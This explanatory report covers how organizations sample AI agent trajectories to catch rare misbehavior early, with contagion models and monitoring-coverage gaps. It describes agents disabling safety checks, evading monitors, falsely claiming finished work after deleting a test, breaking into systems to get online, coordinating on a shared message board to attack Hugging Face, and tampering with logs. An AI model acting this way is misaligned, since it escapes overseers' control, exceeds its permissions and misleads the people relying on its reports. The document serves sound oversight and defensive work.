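# Sampling AI Agent Activity to Catch Rare, Spreading Misbehavior Early

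## Why agent activity has to be sampled, and the terms used

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, often over many steps. A coding agent, for instance, may search a company's files, edit some of them, run programs and send the result to a colleague or another agent. The software around the agent normally logs its activity. The full record of one run is called a trajectory and consists of the messages, the actions and their results, and the agent's reasoning where that is visible. People who oversee agents read trajectories to look for misbehavior, meaning actions that nobody authorized and that the agent's owners would object to, such as getting around an access restriction or faking a test result.

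Organizations now record far more trajectories than anyone can read carefully, so reviewers read only some of them. Which ones they choose affects how soon they learn of a new kind of misbehavior and how much they can infer about the trajectories they don't read.

The volume is largest inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the time people worked. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that growth rate on the value of the researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. OpenAI is an extreme case. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that adoption of Codex, OpenAI's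 platform for coding and other agent work, was lower and more uneven outside the company. Even so, the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures don't measure the number of trajectories, but at three agent workdays to one human workday, OpenAI's researchers could not watch their agents one at a time even if they gave up all other work.

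Reading agent transcripts carefully is expensive, even when the set is small. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes their findings. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Over six days, the team spent roughly $400,000 in credits on AI models that did most of the reading, and OpenAI raised its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

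That comes to about $300 a transcript. Ordinary monitoring would cost less, because these transcripts were exceptionally long and the team went over them repeatedly with different questions. But even at $3 a trajectory, a hundredth of that cost, carefully reading a million trajectories would cost $3 million. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the researchers could fully check, so they had to trust much of it.

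### A running example and its terms

The examples from here on use an invented organization whose agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories a day. It can pay for 2,000 full reviews a day, or one trajectory in 500. A full review catches 80% of the trajectories that contain misbehavior and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Suppose agents begin a new misbehavior, such as switching off a safety check that slows them down. It occurs in 10 trajectories on the first day, and the number doubles every two days. If nobody intervenes, it reaches 320 trajectories a day after ten days and about 10,000 a day, or 1% of all activity, after twenty.

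The review figures are slightly more optimistic than current measurements. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found that the strongest AI auditors caught around 80% of one kind of misbehavior while wrongly flagging 5% of benign transcripts.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, often over many steps | A coding agent that a programmer has asked to fix a bug |
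| Trajectory | The full record of one agent run | The organization logs 1,000,000 a day |
| Case | A trajectory that really contains the misbehavior in question, whether or not anyone has noticed | A run in which the agent switched off the safety check; there are 10 on the first day |
| Prevalence | The share of trajectories in a period that are cases | 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%, on the first day |
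| Full review | A careful, costly reading of one trajectory by a strong model or a person | The budget buys 2,000 a day |
| Screen | A cheap automatic check that runs on all or most trajectories to decide which get a full review | A small classifier scores all 1,000,000 and passes on the 2,000 with the highest scores |
| Sensitivity | The probability that a check flags a trajectory that is a case | 80% for a full review: out of 10 cases it flags 8 on average |
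| False-positive rate | The probability that a check flags a trajectory that is not a case | 1% for a full review: out of 2,000 innocent trajectories it flags about 20 |
| Flag | A single trajectory that a screen or a full review marks as suspicious | Each of those 20 is a flag, though none is a case |
| Alarm | A declaration that misbehavior has appeared or increased in the population | The monitoring team announces that agents have begun switching off the check |

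With these error rates, the organization gets about 20 flags on a day when no agent has done anything wrong, so a flag by itself isn't enough to raise an alarm about its agents in general. The organization has to decide what pattern of flags, or what further evidence about one of them, justifies an alarm.

### Three goals that call for different samples

An organization may sample agent activity to find the first case of a new behavior, to estimate how common a known behavior is, or to notice that a rate has changed. A sample that suits one purpose can be poor for the others.

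Reviewers need only one true case to discover a new kind of misbehavior, as long as they find it soon, so the sample doesn't have to be representative. If they suspect that trouble will start among agents with internet access, they can spend most of the review budget on those agents. A single confirmed case (a flagged trajectory that is also judged to be a case on a second, separate reading) is enough to act on. But cases are rare, and on the first day of the example, 2,000 trajectories picked at random have only about a 2% chance of including any of the 10 cases. Missing one case in five during review matters much less, because a growing problem produces more cases the next day.

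To estimate how common a known behavior is, reviewers need a sample that represents everything the agents did, so every trajectory must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Reviewers who read only suspicious trajectories may find misbehavior in a third of them and still not know whether it occurs in 1% of all activity or in 0.01%. Review errors do limited harm to the estimate if the organization knows how often they happen. Suppose 1% of trajectories are cases, and reviewers flag 80% of cases and 1% of other trajectories. A random sample of 2,000 then produces about 16 correct flags and 20 false ones, and an analyst who knows both flag rates can work back from the 36 flags to roughly 20 cases.

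Hall and Thompson came to a similar view after testing AI auditors on agent transcripts that people had already labeled. They judged the auditors extremely useful for estimating average prevalence, but not feasible when it is very important to catch nearly every instance, because catching more instances also meant sifting through more false alarms. But catching nearly every instance is much harder than finding the first one, so their conclusion doesn't rule out using auditors for early detection.

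The 20 or so false flags a day are an average, and by chance alone the count may be 14 on Monday and 27 on Tuesday. An alarm rule has to tolerate this variation and still respond to a real rise, even though someone checks the count every day and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Counts from different days are comparable only if the way of choosing trajectories and the model that reviews them stay the same, or if the analyst corrects for the difference. Otherwise, a switch to a stricter reviewer, for example, could look like a rise in misbehavior because it produces more flags from unchanged behavior.

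Statisticians use different tools for these jobs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) has one rule for dividing an audit budget to make an estimate as precise as possible, and a separate monitoring procedure whose guarantee holds however often someone inspects the results and whenever they stop. The budget rule assigns more audits to the kinds of runs whose outcome is more uncertain, and only a fixed minimum to those whose outcome seems settled. This makes sense for an estimate but could be a mistake when looking for something new, because activity where nobody has ever seen trouble would get only the minimum, and new trouble may well start there. An organization with all three goals therefore has to divide its 2,000 reviews among them or accept that it will do badly at one.

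### Why not check everything?

Some companies come close to having computers check every trajectory, which might seem to make sampling unnecessary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. Automated investigators then examine possible concerns, using progressively more computation to review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about any likely violation of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models.

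The objection holds for cheap checks. Where a detector costs a fraction of the run it covers, an organization has little reason to leave any trajectory unscreened. But it still has to choose, at a later layer, what to read closely. In OpenAI's design, a detector screens every token, but only some of the activity reaches the expensive investigators, and only the most serious alerts page people. Coverage is also limited. OpenAI required the system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol, and for all tool use by its stronger model Astra. It chose those limits by judging where the risk was highest.

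Even unlimited money for review would not make misbehavior easy to find at the start, when finding it is most valuable. If the organization fully reviewed all 1,000,000 trajectories in the example on the first day, it would flag 8 of the 10 cases, along with about 10,000 innocent trajectories. Someone would then have to pick out the 8, and rereading every flagged trajectory once would take five times as many readings as the organization can normally afford in a day. Further rounds would remove false flags only to the extent that later readers avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. By the twentieth day, the same review would produce about 8,000 correct flags alongside the 10,000 false ones, and hardly anyone could miss the problem.

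*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a related point about people who misuse AI systems. When misuse is rare, most of what a monitor flags is harmless, and review capacity determines how many false positives the operator can allow. The paper cites a protocol by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which reviewers can read 2% of trajectories. In the invented organization, they can read 0.2%. If a screen chooses all the trajectories for review, the operator has to set its threshold high enough to flag no more than about 0.2% of innocent trajectories, even if the screen then misses many cases of misbehavior. Reading only the 2,000 highest-scoring trajectories is also a form of sampling, but it gives every other trajectory no chance of selection, so a misbehavior that scores low can grow for weeks without any full review.

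Sampling is not always necessary. A firm with the same budget but only 1,500 trajectories a day can read them all, and a large firm can read every trajectory from a few agents with unusually dangerous access.

### What other fields contribute

Health agencies, tax offices and security teams also have to find rare events in more material than they can examine, and many of their methods apply to sampling agent activity. Epidemiologists, who study things that spread, can calculate how many people to test, and how often, to discover an infection before it exceeds a given prevalence. They judge a surveillance system partly by how long it takes to discover an outbreak after it starts. Unlike an infection, which passes from host to host, a fault can reach every agent that runs on a model through one change to that model.

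Fraud and tax investigators are scarce, and the people they look for do not want to be found. Tax authorities choose many of their audits by risk score, because random audits mostly turn up honest returns. Some also audit a random set of returns to measure what the scores miss and to keep the scores up to date. Random selection also makes audits harder to evade for anyone who has worked out which returns the scores flag.

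Anomaly detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning, looks for records that differ from the rest, without needing a definition of what counts as wrong. This makes it useful for finding misbehavior nobody has thought to describe. However, most unusual trajectories are innocent, such as those involving an odd task or a rare programming language, and misbehavior that has become common no longer stands out.

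## How misbehavior starts and spreads among agents

In the running example, cases double every two days, but misbehavior doesn't always grow that way. Agents may fail independently, at a steady rate. A shared cause, such as a new model version, prompt or tool, may raise the rate in many agents at once. Or the misbehavior may be contagious, meaning that one agent's output leads others to misbehave. A monitoring design has to catch all three patterns, which produce different daily counts. The table shows average cases per day among 1,000,000 trajectories.

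| Pattern | First day | After 4 days | After 8 days | After 10 days | After 14 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures in 1 of 100,000 runs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared cause, sudden: on day 6 a new prompt for all agents raises the rate to 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Shared cause, gradual: 1 in 1,000 runs of a new model version misbehave, and its share of runs starts at 1% and doubles every two days | 10 | 40 | 160 | 320 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
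| Contagion | 10 | 40 | 160 | 320 | 1,280 | About 10,000 |

Real counts would scatter around these averages, as false flags do. An average of 10 cases a day usually produces between 4 and 16.

A gradual rollout can look exactly like contagion for the first twelve days. An analyst can tell them apart by dividing the cases by the number of runs on the new version. If the version is the cause, that rate stays at 1 in 1,000 while the total climbs. The organization can fix a bad version by withdrawing it, but contagion may continue until someone closes the channel that carries it. Growth in activity can also be mistaken for contagion. When agent use doubles every month, as Emberson estimated for OpenAI, independent failures double too, though their prevalence stays the same.

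### Why some misbehavior has a steady background rate

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for two kinds of misbehavior in about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the agents used at Transluce, which builds tools for analyzing agent behavior. An AI judge assessed each session using a detailed rubric and counted misbehavior as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

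Severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. Severe overselling, in which an agent makes misleading claims about its work, occurred in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. The same caution applies to comparing the two collections, which may differ in their users, tasks and models. Even if none of the 3,671 Transluce sessions contained severe monitor evasion, the true rate could be 1 in 1,500, or more than 600 cases a day in the running example.

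At the public collection's rate, the invented organization would have 19,000 severe cases of monitor evasion a day, and a random sample of 2,000 trajectories would contain about 38. Simple random sampling would therefore be enough to find the first case. For a behavior this common, it is more useful to track whether the rate has changed.

Rates like these don't fall to zero by themselves. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can act differently each time it gets the same task, and over enough runs even an unlikely action will occur. Ordinary work also keeps putting agents in situations that encourage cheating. OpenAI describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files but had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into an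 internal service to get online. This behavior is difficult to train away completely because developers want agents to persist with hard problems. Other misbehavior, such as attacking another company, may be so rare that a single confirmed case is newsworthy.

Before releasing a model, developers can use importance sampling to estimate how often it will misbehave spontaneously, even if ordinary tests are too small to show a single case. They run an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each misbehaving run by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered copy's (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*). If the copy misbehaves in one run in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those runs, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Angell, Singhal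 and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made unsafe versions of models and estimated probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, where plain sampling would usually have found nothing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

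This can't replace sampling live activity. Yang and colleagues worked with small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and estimated the probability of a predefined event for one fixed input at a time. A deployed agent handles a changing mix of tasks, files and tool results, and may misbehave in ways nobody has defined. An estimate for a model running alone also leaves out the influence of other agents.

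### A simple model of contagion

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts an epidemiological model of infectious disease. In this version, an agent can begin to misbehave spontaneously or pick up the misbehavior from something an affected agent produced, such as a message, a shared file or half-finished work. An agent recovers when it corrects itself or when someone isolates or resets it, and it can relapse. The "infection" is in the text an agent works from, so the language model's weights don't change.

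Suppose an affected agent passes material to λ other agents a day, and each recipient adopts the misbehavior with probability q. Affected agents recover at a rate of γ a day, so on average they stay affected for 1/γ days. Before it recovers, one affected agent therefore leads to an average of

R₀ = λq/γ

further cases. Misbehavior can keep growing by contagion only if R₀ is above 1.

The doubling time follows from the same quantities. If s agents a day begin to misbehave spontaneously, and recipients adopt the misbehavior at once, then the number of affected agents, I, changes at the rate

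dI/dt = s + λqI − γI.

Once I is large, s hardly matters, and I grows in proportion to e^(rt), where r = λq − γ is the growth rate. I doubles when e^(rt) reaches 2, which takes ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r, days. In the running example, I doubles every two days, so r is about 0.35. Three contacts a day, a 45% chance of adoption and an average of one day to recovery would give this growth rate and an R₀ of 1.35.

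An organization can't tell from the doubling time alone how hard the spread will be to stop. If agents stay affected for a day, it has to cut transmission by about 26% to bring R₀ down to 1. If they stay affected for only two hours, the same doubling time implies an R₀ of about 1.03, and a 3% cut is enough. But the growth rate does affect how common a behavior becomes before reviewers first find it.

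Misbehavior may be spreading between agents even when the daily count is steady. If R₀ is below 1, each spontaneous case starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R₀) cases, including the first. A steady 10 cases a day could therefore be 10 independent failures or, if R₀ is 0.8, 2 spontaneous cases that each lead to an average of 4 more. In the second situation, a modest rise in R₀, perhaps from a new shared folder, could start an outbreak even if agents misbehave on their own no more often than before.

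Even when R₀ is above 1, a behavior can die out early by chance. In this model, the chain from a single spontaneous case dies out with probability 1/R₀, which is 74% in the example. Reviewers could see a contagious behavior appear and vanish several times before it spreads widely, so its disappearance would be weak evidence that it was harmless.

The model is highly simplified. Wu and colleagues note that limited capacity, repeated contact between the same agents and shared causes can all change the threshold, so an organization would have to estimate R₀ in its own deployment. Files also complicate recovery, because a message can stay in a shared folder and affect new agents long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running.

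### Do agents pick up misbehavior from one another?

Misbehavior spreads between agents only if the recipients adopt what they receive and there is a channel to reach them. Wu and colleagues tested these two conditions separately. To test adoption, they built 20 executable scenarios in areas such as incident response, medical communication and finance. In each, an agent could inspect the situation and then take either a harmful action or a safe one that completed the job. A log that the agent couldn't alter recorded what it did.

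Each agent got a normal version of the task, a direct request to do the harmful thing, and an unsafe trajectory to take over. The trajectories came from a modified Qwen-27B model with weakened refusals and stopped just before the harmful command ran. The new agent saw the trajectory as its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". The main comparison covered four model routes, each a model accessed through a particular provider. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

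| Model route | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Injected unsafe trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts misbehavior, and usually refuses when asked to misbehave, may still finish misbehavior that another agent started. Qwen nearly always complied with the direct request, so the difference for it is too small to mean much.

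The harmful command at the end of the trajectory seems to have mattered most. DeepSeek did no harm when it inherited only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a trajectory, but it did harm in 85% of scenarios when it inherited the complete trajectory. The lack of harm with partial trajectories is only somewhat reassuring, because DeepSeek never completed the job safely in those runs; it timed out or left the task unresolved.

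Wu and colleagues looked for channels between separate agent runs in 14 public testing setups, where runs often share some infrastructure. In one setup, mini-SWE-agent, each run had its own container (an isolated software environment), but the default settings put the containers on the same network. The researchers started a small service in one container and, from a second container, read three freshly generated messages. The same kind of attempt failed in Harbor, where each project had its own network. Shared accounts and workspaces offered other possible routes, including between runs that didn't overlap in time.

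The researchers did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. They supplied the network address and used no AI model in the network test, so they showed that a channel existed but did not show that agents would find it. They also ran each scenario only once per condition. Zero harmful runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, so the normal-task runs are too few to estimate a rate as low as 10 in a million. An agent may also trust what looks like its own earlier work more than a note from a stranger, in which case adoption through ordinary messages would be lower.

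*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of 12 agents that influenced one another repeatedly. The agents all used the small model Llama-3.1-8B and had to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss.

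The researchers used only the rounds without adversaries to forecast the adversaries' effect. They measured how likely an agent was to dismiss when its memory held zero to five dismissals. They then added the adversaries' constant dismissals and calculated where the honest agents' dismissal rate would settle, which is the rate that stays the same once agents respond to it. For two, four and five adversaries, the forecasts were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. The mean absolute error was 0.58 percentage points. This is less impressive than it looks, because the three results were close together and a constant guess of 65% would have missed by only about 3 points on average. The same method also came within 5 points for groups of 24 and 48 agents, though it tended to forecast too much dismissal.

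Magistrali and Shani called a group captured when at least 75% of its honest agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. Their method forecasts average behavior but not when a group will be captured. When they replaced the adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, average behavior returned close to its earlier level. This resembles contagion with R₀ below 1, since the adversaries shifted the group only while they were present. But in all four groups where the researchers removed the adversaries without replacing them, the remaining agents later crossed the capture threshold again.

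Tests of single agents would have missed much of this. When agents worked alone, their dismissal rates for two alerts differed by 4 percentage points. In a group, the gap was 28 points, even without adversaries. So an organization might learn something about its exposure from ordinary logs of agents reading one another's work. But the experiment used one small model, the instructions rewarded agents for agreeing, and dismissal wasn't clearly wrong in the main scenario, so the numbers may not apply to other systems.

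### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of misbehavior in a large population of agents. According to OpenAI, the misbehavior began on May 12, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking for it in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. An internal team noticed some of this around May 26. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of Artifactory on July 6, which erased the messages.

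Evaluations restarted the next day, with tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task created a folder in Artifactory whose name was a request for help. METR found that 53 agents had posted on this new board within three hours and 76 within six. By July 13 about 1,200 had taken part.

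Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored their work. They thought Hugging Face might hold clues about it. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in all. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19, though it says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe.

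The counts by themselves don't prove contagion. Participation rose partly because OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and it fell when runs ended, not because agents thought better of it. There are also several explanations of how so many agents came to the same place:

- Their circumstances may have led them there separately. Impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways around the rules, Artifactory was one of the few tools within reach, and METR notes that agents could see one another's activity in it.
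- Training may have prepared them. OpenAI states that the main model had trained during the period when the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned to look for one. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests something similar about a related episode, in which OpenAI agents exchanged thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki. Training may have put the wiki's location into the model's weights, but Willison presents this as an open question.
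- They may have had another channel that investigators haven't recognized. Wu and colleagues raise this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence for it.

A shared cause seems the better explanation for the discovery of the board. Agents with similar training and problems were searching the same service, and they had set up a different board there about five hours before the main one. They also invented some things in parallel. For example, METR describes two agents that separately had the idea of a personal mailbox on the board, before another agent explicitly copied it.

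In the attack, by contrast, hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours of one agent's discovery and used credentials and methods they had read about on the board. It's hard to see how they could have done this independently. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* reports that OpenAI also lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of the causes.

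Shared training may have made this contagion much stronger. About 95% of the agents involved used the same internal model, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Such training could raise q in every agent at once. A new model version might then push R₀ above 1 even if it misbehaves no more often than the old version when working alone.

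## Choosing the unit and listing the population

To draw a sample, reviewers need a unit to draw and a list to draw it from. The unit in the running example is the trajectory, but reviewers could also draw single actions, agents with all their runs, or whole groups of agents that share a prompt, a memory or a task. The choice of unit limits what they can find. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a reviewer who read one agent's trajectory might have seen it copy an attack from the message board, but would have learned little about how many other agents were doing the same.

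### Actions, trajectories, agents or groups

| Unit | What reviewers can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, such as one command | Acts that are wrong in almost any context, such as posting a password on a public website | Acts that are wrong only in light of the task or of what the agent did before or afterwards |
| A trajectory | Misbehavior within one run, including false claims about the work | Plans that span several runs |
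| An agent, with all its runs over a period | Habits, and plans that the agent carries from run to run in its notes or memory | Coordination with other agents |
| A group of agents with a shared prompt, memory or task | Coordination, copying and faults with a shared cause | Trouble in other groups, because each group uses up many reviews |

A case Zhang found shows why a single action is often too small a unit. A coding agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and then announced that the tests were converted. Programmers often delete tests for good reasons, and agents constantly announce that they have finished. A reviewer has to read the deletion, the announcement and the task together to see that the claim was false.

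Reading single actions doesn't necessarily find more cases either. Suppose each trajectory contains 50 actions and takes 50 times as much work to read as one action. With the work needed to read 2,000 trajectories, reviewers could read 100,000 of the day's 50 million actions, which is also one in 500. If a case contains only one telltale action, they are equally likely to read it either way, and reading whole trajectories also gives them the context. Sampling single actions works better when a case contains several telltale actions. With ten, reviewers have about a 2% chance of reading at least one, compared with a 0.2% chance of drawing the whole trajectory.

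A single trajectory is too small a unit for catching some misbehavior. For example, one agent might save customer records to a shared folder, as its task requires, and another might mistake them for test data and publish them. Each trajectory may look harmless alone. Reviewers who draw one trajectory in 500 at random have a 1-in-250,000 chance of drawing both halves of a given pair. Even with 320 such pairs a day, they would wait about two years, on average, to draw both halves of one. If every trajectory belonged to a known pair, they could instead draw 1,000 of the 500,000 pairs each day and read both halves together, which would cut the average wait to less than two days.

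The organization often won't know which trajectories belong together. A log may record that an agent started a sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the first one's task), but not that two otherwise unrelated runs left messages for each other in a package store. Analysts may have to find such links afterwards by comparing many trajectories.

Groups also overlap, and no single grouping suits every fault. A trajectory belongs to one agent, to the set of runs with the same prompt, and to the set of runs with the same tool. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used skills, which let people share instructions for complex workflows. A faulty skill could therefore affect agents whose owners have nothing else in common.

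The trajectory is usually the best unit to sample, provided the log also records each run's agent, prompt version, memory, tools and parent task. Reviewers can then draw individual trajectories and pull up related ones when something looks odd. For agents that work for days or weeks, the organization should split the record into pieces of perhaps a few hundred actions each. Otherwise a run might not be available for review until it ends.

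The organization has to state its chosen unit alongside any rate. Zhang's rates, for example, are shares of coding sessions, not of actions or users. If 100 agents with the same bad prompt each misbehave in one run, the organization has 100 cases but only one affected group.

### Gaps in the sampling frame

The list or log from which reviewers draw is called the sampling frame. They can't sample anything that isn't in it, and a log of agent activity can be incomplete for several reasons:

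- A team may run agents on its own machines, or through an old tool that nobody connected to the central log.
- Sub-agents may send their records to another system. The parent's trajectory then shows what it asked for and what it got back, but not how the sub-agent did the work.
- People may delete logs to save space or in the course of a repair, as OpenAI did when it reinstalled Artifactory and erased the agents' messages. Agents may also tamper with logs, which is why Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat the systems that record agent activity as security-critical.
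- Contracts or privacy rules may keep reviewers out of some customers' data. This doesn't always rule out automated analysis. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, studied Codex use through an automated pipeline designed to protect privacy.

The opposite error, listing a run twice, is easier to fix. A run that appears in two logs has two chances of being selected, so analysts have to remove the duplicate or adjust for the extra chance.

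A larger sample doesn't make up for missing records. Suppose the invented organization logs 1,000,000 trajectories a day, but its agents produce another 60,000 that nobody logs. Even if reviewers read every logged trajectory without error and found 100 cases, the true total could be anything from 100 to 60,100. Reviewers can't assume that the unlogged trajectories resemble the logged ones, because they are likely to come from new, improvised or private setups, which may lack other safeguards too. If a misbehavior began in those setups, reviewers couldn't find it until it appeared in logged trajectories.

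An organization can look for gaps in its log by comparing it with a separate count. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR recommends companies account for all inference (the computation a model does when someone uses it) and check it against the monitor's logs. For example, the organization could add up the tokens its servers generated for each team and subtract the tokens in that team's logged trajectories. A large remainder would point to missing runs, even if nobody had registered the deployment that produced them. This check wouldn't reveal agents that employees run on another company's servers, so the organization would also need to look at bills and network traffic.

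It can also start harmless test runs through each known route and check whether they reach the log. If all 300 of 300 runs through a route arrive, it can be about 95% confident that the route loses fewer than 1% of such runs.

### What companies have published about coverage

Little is publicly known about how much agent activity companies monitor. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had released information about offline monitoring, in which monitors review agents' actions after agents take them.

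In March 2026, OpenAI stated that its monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic, mostly because of custom or local setups. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) looked at internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 that went through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface through which software calls its models. They estimated that 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring by July 21. For the portion from internal Codex agents, the estimate was 99.2%.

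OpenAI's March figure of over 99.9% was for coding agents, so the closer comparison is the 99.2% for Codex, and the figure of 94% or less doesn't show that coverage fell. Even the Codex figure isn't directly comparable, because "eligible" has a narrow meaning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), eligible traffic was supposed to reach a monitor, but errors, overload or bugs could still stop some of it. The monitor also skipped the steps in which agents condense their memory, which probably left around 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. OpenAI fixed this during the exercise and was already expanding the system, so none of these figures describes its current coverage.

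The 75% to 94% figure also leaves out agents on OpenAI's internal research inference service, because the testers could not determine how much traffic it handled. Reinforcement learning training runs were not covered when the exercise began, although OpenAI had reportedly monitored some of them between March and June. These omissions matter because the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began with an agent in training.

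Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports 100% coverage for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most used internal platform alone. A figure like this depends on a complete count of agent activity, because an uncounted deployment can't lower it.

A sampling frame can also include traffic that the monitor skips, since that traffic may still be in a log that reviewers can sample. For example, OpenAI was able to give METR transcripts from the Hugging Face attack even though it had not detected the attack at the time. An organization should therefore track both the percentage of activity it records and the percentage of that recorded activity its monitors read.

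GovAI recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, because a single overall percentage can hide a serious gap. A company that monitors 99.9% of 950,000 coding runs and half of 50,000 training runs has overall coverage of 97.4%, but leaves 25,000 training runs unmonitored. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators working inside AI companies test whether monitors cover all internal deployment contexts. This would help show whether a company's list of deployment types is complete.

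### Why similar trajectories carry less information

Even with a complete frame, 2,000 reviews can provide only as much information as a much smaller simple random sample if reviewers take several trajectories from each agent. An agent's trajectories may share a prompt, tools and memory, so after the first few, each additional one adds little. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if learning that one of an agent's trajectories is a case gives no information about its others, and 1 if, for each agent, either all trajectories are cases or none are. When a few agents misbehave in 30% of their trajectories and the rest never do, ρ is about 0.3.

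Suppose reviewers read m trajectories from each agent they choose and score each trajectory 1 if it is a case and 0 if not. If one score has variance σ², two scores from the same agent have covariance ρσ². The variance of the agent's total is therefore

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent trajectories it would be just mσ². The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

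Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally precise. If the organization reads 10 trajectories from each of 200 agents and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so its 2,000 reviews are as precise as about 540 independent ones. Suppose the true prevalence is 1% and reviewers make no errors. With 2,000 independent reviews, the estimate would fall between about 0.6% and 1.4% on 19 days out of 20. With 10 reviews from each of 200 agents, the range would be about 0.2% to 1.8%. An analyst who forgot the design effect could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for a rise in misbehavior.

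Batches can also delay the first discovery. Suppose 10,000 agents each do 100 runs a day and 10 of them misbehave every time, which makes 1,000 cases a day. A random sample of 2,000 of that day's trajectories has about an 86% chance of including at least one case. If reviewers instead take 10 trajectories from each of 200 agents, the chance is only 18%, because they will see a case only if they happen to choose one of the 10 bad agents.

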